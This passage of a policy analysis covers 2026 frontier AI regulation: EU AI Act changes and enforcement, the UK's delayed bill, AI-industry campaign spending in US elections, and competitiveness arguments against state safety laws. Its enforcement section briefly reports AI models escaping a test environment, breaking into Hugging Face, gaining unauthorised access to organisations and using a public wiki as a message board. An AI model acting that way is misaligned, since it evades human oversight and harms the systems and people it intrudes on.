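| High-risk systems such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The omnibus also exempts machinery from direct application of the act and bans apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

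Accounts differ on how much industry gained. In *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, Köver (2026) described the deal as weakening the rules for industry's benefit. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed the requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because a company selling recruitment software gained sixteen months without the main duties, but most of those duties will still take effect.

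There was also a practical case for delaying the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists late technical standards, unclear governance and high compliance costs among the reasons for the package. Companies were supposed to use the standards to show that their high-risk systems complied. The argument about standards did not apply to general-purpose models, which already had a code and whose duties had been in force for months when the Commission made its proposal. This probably explains why the model rules survived more intact, more than any difference in lobbying does. Few European companies were in the upper tier, so governments also had less reason to spend effort on those rules.

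For developers of frontier models, the omnibus mainly changed who supervises their products. According to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, the AI Office in Brussels now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that companies build on their own models. For example, it will mostly be the one to supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model. National authorities keep control in areas such as policing, border management and finance. The change gives the AI Office more power, but it also spares companies from dealing with a separate regulator in each of the 27 member countries.

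Technology companies lobbied on these issues with growing budgets. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from companies' declarations in the EU's Transparency Register that the digital industry was spending about €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up by a third from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone declared about €10 million. Like the American totals, these sums cover lobbying on many laws besides the one on AI. The date of the model rules did not change as spending rose.

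### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit responsible had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

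The first test had already come in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

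The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than thirty companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

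In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said the company had filed an incident report but would not say when. The act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

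OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

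It is unclear whether the act covers the two July incidents, because both happened during tests and the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the act for this reason. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to use for a model already on sale when it was tested. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the EU's rules will have a large gap, whereas SB 53 at least covers models that companies use internally.

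Safety groups are also lobbying over enforcement. In a November letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, their main complaint is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing they used. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations. A unit of 36 people will struggle to do that for every frontier developer, even with strong legal powers.

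### The United Kingdom's delayed bill

The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. In November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government was in a bitter dispute with musicians and writers. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. These explanations, which come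 mostly from unnamed officials, suggest that ministers worried about how Washington and the companies would react, but they do not show that any company asked for the delay.

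## Did campaign money change which bills could pass?

From August 2025, companies and investors with a stake in AI policy put more than $150 million into American political groups. Some wanted to weaken or override state AI laws, while others wanted more regulation. The groups favouring regulation spent more on federal candidates. There is little evidence that any of this money stopped a frontier AI bill, but it may have discouraged legislators from writing one.

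### Who formed the committees

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry side, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

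Leading the Future probably received less than the press reported. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that it raised $125 million and had paid out about $52 million by early November, which should have left more than $70 million. But Stan reports that it ended the elections with just over $20 million. The large donations listed by Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, total $75 million, which fits that balance much better. The higher total may include pledges that donors never paid. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

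The San Francisco Public Press reported that Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own. One works only in California, and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates in other states. All three frontier AI laws came from state legislatures, so this money supports the people most likely to vote on such bills. But Meta also faces state social media and child-safety laws, so its spending can't be read as opposition to frontier bills alone.

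Public First is the main network in favour of regulation. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $40 million from Anthropic and does not have to name its donors. Koltai found in federal filings that the nonprofit had given about $24 million to three super PACs, most of it to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition has a limited effect because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's gift on its other work and other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PACs.

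Two newer groups focus on defeating candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI company employees and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by October. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps run the other group, Tomorrow Together. Gage calls both groups populist because they object mainly to who controls AI. A victory for either group is therefore weaker evidence of support for frontier safety bills than a victory for Public First.

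By 6 November 2026, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on federal candidates, according to Gage. Groups favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million and the industry side $27.9 million. A separate tracker by the technology writer Molly White puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Neither total covers Meta's spending on state candidates, and the committees had another federal report due on 3 December.

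### How money can affect a bill without changing votes

Most legislators never write an AI bill, but many will vote for a colleague's. A political committee that deters two or three potential authors can therefore achieve more than one that changes twenty votes, because the other members never get a bill to vote on. It can do this by attacking one author, who then has to raise more money and respond to the advertisements. Legislators in other states can see the consequences of writing such a bill.

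Money can also influence the official who decides whether to sign a bill. A governor seeking re-election may want a donor's support, or may not want the donor to support an opponent.

Sledge traces the approach to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent heavily against candidates who favoured strict rules, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. It claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that such committees get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them.

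Leading the Future started almost a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so it could not have influenced either decision. The new committees could have influenced the final weeks of work on SB 53, when California legislators removed the audits, and Governor Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act in December 2025, but no public document connects them to a particular change in either text.

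Campaign money may have mattered more in Hochul's case, because she was running for re-election. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Leading the Future donated to her campaign and attacked one of the bill's sponsors. But supporters of the bill had raised money for her too. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois audit requirement unchanged, is a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns, so donors had less to offer him. The contrast fits the idea that money buys goodwill, but OpenAI and Anthropic's support also made Pritzker's decision easier.

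### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, where Jerrold Nadler was retiring. By late November, Leading the Future was working to defeat him while his bill still awaited Hochul's signature.

The attack could have pushed the talks over her amendments in either direction. It gave Bores a reason to settle, but he also needed a signed law to campaign on, which would have made a veto more damaging to him. His co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said the opposition to Bores was "focused solely and wholly" on the AI bill. Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

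The advertisements often focused on subjects other than AI regulation. Some attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies software to US immigration authorities. Bores said he left because of the company's immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. The attacks made tactical sense because Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were more likely to be angry about deportations than about a law requiring safety frameworks.

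Both sides used this approach elsewhere. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for one praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. A voter who saw only these advertisements would not have known that the election had anything to do with AI, so the results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI laws. The results could still frighten legislators, who would know why the money had been spent.

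Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Some of the difference may come from allied groups. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had separately pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

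Bores came second in the primary on 23 June. Another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, won, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had not replaced a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The advertisements may not have decided the race, since almost twice as much outside AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him, and Lasher had the support of Nadler, for whom he had once worked.

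Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. In June he wrote that the race would show every other politician whether anyone could challenge the industry, according to The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026). His defeat could discourage legislators from writing frontier bills that might attract $8 million in attacks, although the $15 million spent to help him might encourage some. Few state legislators could count on similar help, because Public First cannot spend $15 million on every legislator who writes a safety bill.

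The result in California was more encouraging for legislators who write frontier AI bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat in Congress with Public First's support. The other state legislator best known for writing a frontier AI bill lost his race for Congress.

### What happened in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's committees had failed while safety committees "won big", and predicted that members of Congress would fear the industry's money less. The judgment about the industry's committees is well supported. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat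 who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's results were more mixed than Hashim's summary suggests. The table uses the general-election races Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network and candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: Republicans in competitive races | 0 | 3 |
| Leading the Future: Democrat in Florida's 25th district | 1 | 0 |
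| Public First: Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Public First: Republicans | 1 | 4 |

Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. The Democrats in the table won all five of their races, whichever network backed them, and the Republicans lost seven of eight. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, defeated Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. There is no sign that voters were choosing between views on AI regulation, so the result is not evidence that they supported the industry side.

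All six candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together lost, and so did all five opposed by Guardrails Alliance in the general election. Both populist groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans, and their defeats may reflect the national swing in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is harder to attribute to that swing, but one race is not enough to show that AI was the reason.

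A committee can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. White reports that Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could produce a similar figure. A committee that backed 40 candidates and lost only three competitive races could claim a 92.5% win rate.

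The AI committees mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. This money can still buy influence, because a candidate who was certain to win will be in Congress next year and will know who helped. Its effect would appear in meetings and amendments rather than in election results.

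An earlier tally by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is little evidence about AI, since cryptocurrency companies supplied most of the money. They spent $64 million opposing Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate, but he won.

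In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, notes that more voters said the same of other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hashim thought that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

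The AI issues that mattered to voters were mostly ones that frontier bills don't address. Sledge reported shortly before the election that public anger over data centres and AI's threat to jobs had soared. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its electricity use may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should hire an outside auditor. But the results make it riskier for politicians to be seen as friendly to the industry, which could help frontier bills indirectly.

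### Could the money have deterred bills that nobody saw?

Legislators kept writing frontier bills after the committees formed. If Leading the Future hoped to deter them from taking up the subject, it failed. Illinois senators introduced several bills in early 2026, and the Illinois House unanimously passed a bill requiring audits less than four weeks before the Bores primary. A month after Bores lost, six members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act.

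Neither bill is a perfect test of whether legislators feared campaign spending against them. Illinois legislators had little reason to expect an attack over a bill that OpenAI supported. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants from Congress. A stricter bill with no such concession, or one that every major developer opposed, would have been a better test.

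The threat also brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. He feared that politicians would feel they "can't say anything" if a rich and ruthless group might go after them. Other donors gave similar reasons. By their own side's count, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by October. That count includes some groups and donations that other trackers may leave out. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

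Campaign money could still have deterred legislators without leaving a public record. A legislator who privately decides not to write a bill leaves no draft, and one who removes an audit requirement before introducing a bill may never explain why. Researchers could look for indirect signs, such as fewer or weaker bills in states where Meta's committees spent the most. But they would have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Trump administration's threats to sue states over their AI laws, which began in the same months. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is committed to a "multi-cycle effort", so legislators drafting bills in 2027 will still have to consider whether it might spend against them.

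## Do the competitiveness claims hold up?

Companies and investors have opposed most frontier AI bills by arguing that safety rules would make a state or country lose companies, investment or its lead over rivals. They often make four of these competitiveness claims together: developers will leave the state, compliance will crush start-ups, a patchwork of state laws will slow everyone, and China will overtake the United States. Little evidence supports any of the four as an objection to the laws that have passed. Some would be much stronger objections to a law that made developers wait for permission to release a model.

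Two letters opposing SB 1047 in August 2024 set out these claims unusually fully. Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August has a section on California's economy. OpenAI's letter of 21 August, written by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argues almost entirely from competitiveness and national security (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kwon did mention the safety frameworks and the attorney general's role, but he objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what they required.

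### Would companies leave the state?

The claim that AI developers would leave rests on how easily they can move. They depend on skilled people, software and computing power, and other states would welcome all three. If one state adds costs and legal risks that the others don't, a developer can avoid them by moving or by not offering its models there. Kwon warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs to leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Andreessen Horowitz added that developers could not avoid the bill just by choosing not to sell or release their models.

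Whether a developer can escape a state AI law by moving depends on whom the law covers. Wiener told OpenAI that leaving California made no sense because his bill applied to any company doing business there. The bill's text did not include that condition, so Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could escape it by moving. A developer can escape a law like Illinois's only by giving up its customers in the state. California would be an expensive market to give up because it has the world's fourth-largest economy, as Lehane (2025) reminded Governor Newsom.

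The Supreme Court would probably let states regulate in this way. Andreessen Horowitz cited a 2023 case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, for the principle that a state may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefits. But in that case the court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

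The firm named Apple, HP and Tesla as evidence that companies do leave. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of HP's two successors, moved their headquarters to Texas, while Apple announced a large new campus in North Carolina. All three decisions date from 2020 or 2021, before any state had proposed a frontier AI bill. They show that California can lose technology companies, but not that AI safety rules would cause them to leave.

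SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no frontier developer is publicly reported to have left California because of it. Companies in the state raised about $366 billion in venture capital from January to 20 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). This was almost double the previous full-year record and more than three times what the other 49 states raised together. California's share of American venture capital had already risen from 46.9% in 2023 to 54.2% in 2024 and 62% in 2025 (Axios, 2026).

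GovTech (2026) put California's share of the money raised in 2026 at around 90%, which is probably too high. American companies had already raised $412.7 billion by the end of June (Axios, 2026), so the $366 billion California had raised by late August was less than 89% of the national total. California reportedly raised more than three times as much as the other states combined, which implies a share above 75%.

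OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in one round, and Anthropic, which raised $95 billion in two, account for nearly 60% of the state's total. The remaining $149 billion or so is still more than companies in the other 49 states raised combined.

These figures rule out a mass withdrawal of investment from California, but not a smaller loss. AI investment grew so fast in 2026 that a loss of a few per cent would be hard to detect, and nobody knows how much California would have raised without SB 53. Money raised there can also pay for data centres elsewhere. SB 53 places much lighter requirements on developers than SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Whether SB 1047 would have driven developers away remains untested.

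Texas overtook California in Fortune 500 headquarters in June 2026, by 57 to 56. *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms* (Altus, 2026) linked the news to a proposed tax on billionaires. A tax on a founder's whole fortune is a far stronger reason to move than a duty to publish a safety framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, after its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. A company planning to leave because of the law would be unlikely to ask for that.

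### Have companies withheld products from Europe?

Companies can also respond to a law by withholding a product. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had announced in the summer of 2024 that they would keep some AI products out of the EU because of its regulations. It added that SB 1047 resembled the EU's AI Act in significant ways.

Both cases were mainly about laws other than the AI Act. According to the article the firm cited on Apple, the cause was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open their systems to rivals. Meta was worried that European privacy law might not let it train models on its users' posts. Apple brought most of its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release. Meta later released further Llama models under licences that excluded European users from the versions that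 could process images.

These cases still support part of the departure claim. Two of the world's richest companies were willing to make the EU's roughly 450 million people wait. Companies can also withhold products from individual American states. In 2018 Google launched an app feature that matched users' selfies to portraits in museums, but left out Illinois and Texas, which both restrict the collection of face data.

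In each case, the law affected how the product worked or what data it could use. SB 53 and its counterparts require documents and reports, which a company can supply without changing the model. Once it has written them for California, it gains nothing by withholding the same model from New York. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also kept offering their models in the EU since August 2025, when the AI Act began imposing heavier duties on them than any American state does.

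### Do the laws crush start-ups?

Writing a safety framework or hiring a lawyer costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes up a larger share of the small company's revenue. Andreessen Horowitz argued that AI start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers, while large companies have "armies" of them. A law meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

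There are few published estimates of compliance costs. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, had several language models estimate the work required by New York's RAISE Act as it stood before Governor Hochul rewrote it. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or $321,000 to $843,000 at $300 an hour. The higher figure is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but about 17% for one with $5 million.

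These numbers are rough because they rely on a language model's guess at a company's workload. They cover paperwork but not the cost of running safety tests, and they leave out Illinois's audits, which nobody can price reliably before they begin in 2028. But the calculation supports the firm's point about fixed costs and shows why an exemption for small companies matters so much.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the exemptions would not last. It pointed out that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model takes 10^25 operations to train would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. The firm compared SB 1047 to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would include today's smartphones. The firm was right that a threshold counted in operations becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper.

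The state laws largely avoid this problem because their revenue test exempts start-ups from the most expensive duties, however much computing power they use. A company that only builds products on someone else's model, as most AI start-ups do, normally has no duties under these laws.

Start-ups can also suffer indirectly. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they might suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. SB 53 has no provision for such an order. Sudden loss of access is a real risk, though. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and no state safety law could have caused or prevented that.

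The investment figures are weaker evidence about start-ups than they seem. More than 4,000 Californian start-ups raised money in the first eight months of 2026, and Axios found in January that California led in the number of start-ups funded as well as in dollars. But deals of $100 million or more made up over 81% of American venture investment in the first half of the year. Foley's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) warns founders that record totals do not mean money is easy to raise. The concentration also predates the law. NVCA (2026), the venture investors' trade association, attributed about $215 billion of the roughly $320 billion invested in 2025 to AI, which left about $105 billion for companies outside AI.

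### How far does the comparison with GDPR reach?

The best evidence that regulation can hurt start-ups comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In a working paper later that year, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European and American technology companies before and after that date. Relative to the US, the number of venture deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

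*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, later found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared after GDPR and that the rate of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers in the weeks after the law took effect, and that Google's share of that market grew. Andreessen Horowitz feared this pattern, in which a rule aimed partly at large companies leaves them stronger.

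The investment study measures a gap between Europe and America, which can overstate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, Europe loses $10 million but the gap grows by $20 million. The study also covers only the law's first months, when companies understood it least. But several studies using different data find an effect in the same direction, so dismissing it would be unreasonable.

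The larger problem with applying these findings to frontier AI laws is that GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, including a two-person start-up with a mailing list, while the state AI laws put their main duties on a handful of large companies. GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR findings are therefore good evidence against a frontier law without thresholds, but weak evidence against SB 53. As with GDPR, though, uncertainty can put investors off before a regulator has fined anyone, so a vaguely worded threshold could discourage investment even in companies that turn out to be exempt.

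### Is there a patchwork?

People in every state use the same frontier model, and its developer can't easily train a different version for each state. If fifty states set their own definitions, deadlines and tests, the developer must satisfy all of them, and two states' rules might conflict. Kwon added that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, leaving both less able to deal with risks such as biological weapons. He made this argument when no state had a frontier law.

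Three states now have frontier AI safety laws, so the laws can be checked for conflicts. Two laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. If one is only stricter, a company can comply with both by following it everywhere. The table compares the provisions most likely to cause trouble for a large developer.

| Issue | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
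| Who has the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | No adjustment needed |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Same | Same | One document |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours everywhere |
| Statement of ownership and fees | None | Required | Required | File and pay in two states |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Hire one auditor |

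The laws differ in three ways but do not conflict. The differences add some cost, mainly for the audit, but a company would face that cost even if Illinois were the only state with a frontier law. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a de facto national standard, and George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly.

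Industry groups have also changed their objections. In 2025, Tech:NYC asked New York to match California's law. When Illinois added audits in 2026, the American Innovators Network objected that the states no longer shared one framework, although it had fought New York's bill. Wanting consistent laws is reasonable, but a group that opposes each new law and then objects when the next one differs is probably more concerned with what the laws require.

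The patchwork claim is stronger for AI laws in general. States have passed many different rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots, and a company that sells products in several of these areas has to track them all. Yet Kwon wrote in his letter that states should keep making rules on deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept state laws in the areas where they varied most. It opposed them on frontier safety, though the state laws since passed on that subject are nearly identical.

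The three laws could still diverge, since New York's new office can write additional reporting rules and each legislature can amend its own law. Michigan or Massachusetts could also choose a different design. For now, the claim that a patchwork of laws is slowing frontier developers is unsupported.

### How close is China?

Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. A year later, Lehane gave Newsom a similar warning, comparing the situation to the Space Race and asking him to imagine California's aerospace industry tied up in regulation. The argument holds only if the American lead is small, safety duties would slow American developers enough to matter, and Chinese developers don't face similar burdens at home.

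The lead in models is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of capabilities, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. For earlier Chinese models it was 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

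Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle software tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)).

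Its successor did much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newer model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated computer networks. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on such tasks, and says the gap has broadly held. All these comparisons may understate the American lead, because the leading American developers have stronger unreleased models.

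America's lead in computing power is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's real advantage was its greater number of advanced chips. Later estimates support the point about chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They calculated how much electricity the chips inside could use from the heat those units could remove, then combined this with sales data to estimate the number of chips.

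They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

The size of the gap depends on what is counted. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. But *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that China's data centres will have over 24 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States, which is little more than twice as much. Gigawatts measure electricity, and Chinese chips do less computing with each unit of it. Many of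 those data centres also do work that has little to do with AI.

### Could safety duties cost America its lead?

The state laws do not make a developer wait before releasing a model. Staff can write the safety framework and model report while others finish training and testing. Even if, pessimistically, the paperwork delayed every release by a week, that would use up 7 of the 93 days in Raschka's comparison, or about 8%. The loss would not grow with each model, because American developers would always be one week behind where they would have been.

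The financial cost is even smaller. If compliance in all three states cost OpenAI $1 million a year, that would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the $122 billion it raised in March. Decisions about chips affect competitiveness far more than any plausible cost of writing reports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls.

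Some safety requirements would help preserve America's lead, especially requirements to secure models against theft. A Chinese developer that stole an American model's weights would close the gap immediately, without the chips or research used to train it. Wiener argued in his reply to OpenAI that testing models for catastrophic risks would strengthen national security. Neither letter weighed these benefits against the costs.

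Chinese developers also have rules to follow. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess their services' security and register with the government any service that could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like approval before release. The national regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. An official technical standard calls for testing models with at least 2,000 questions and sets minimum pass rates.

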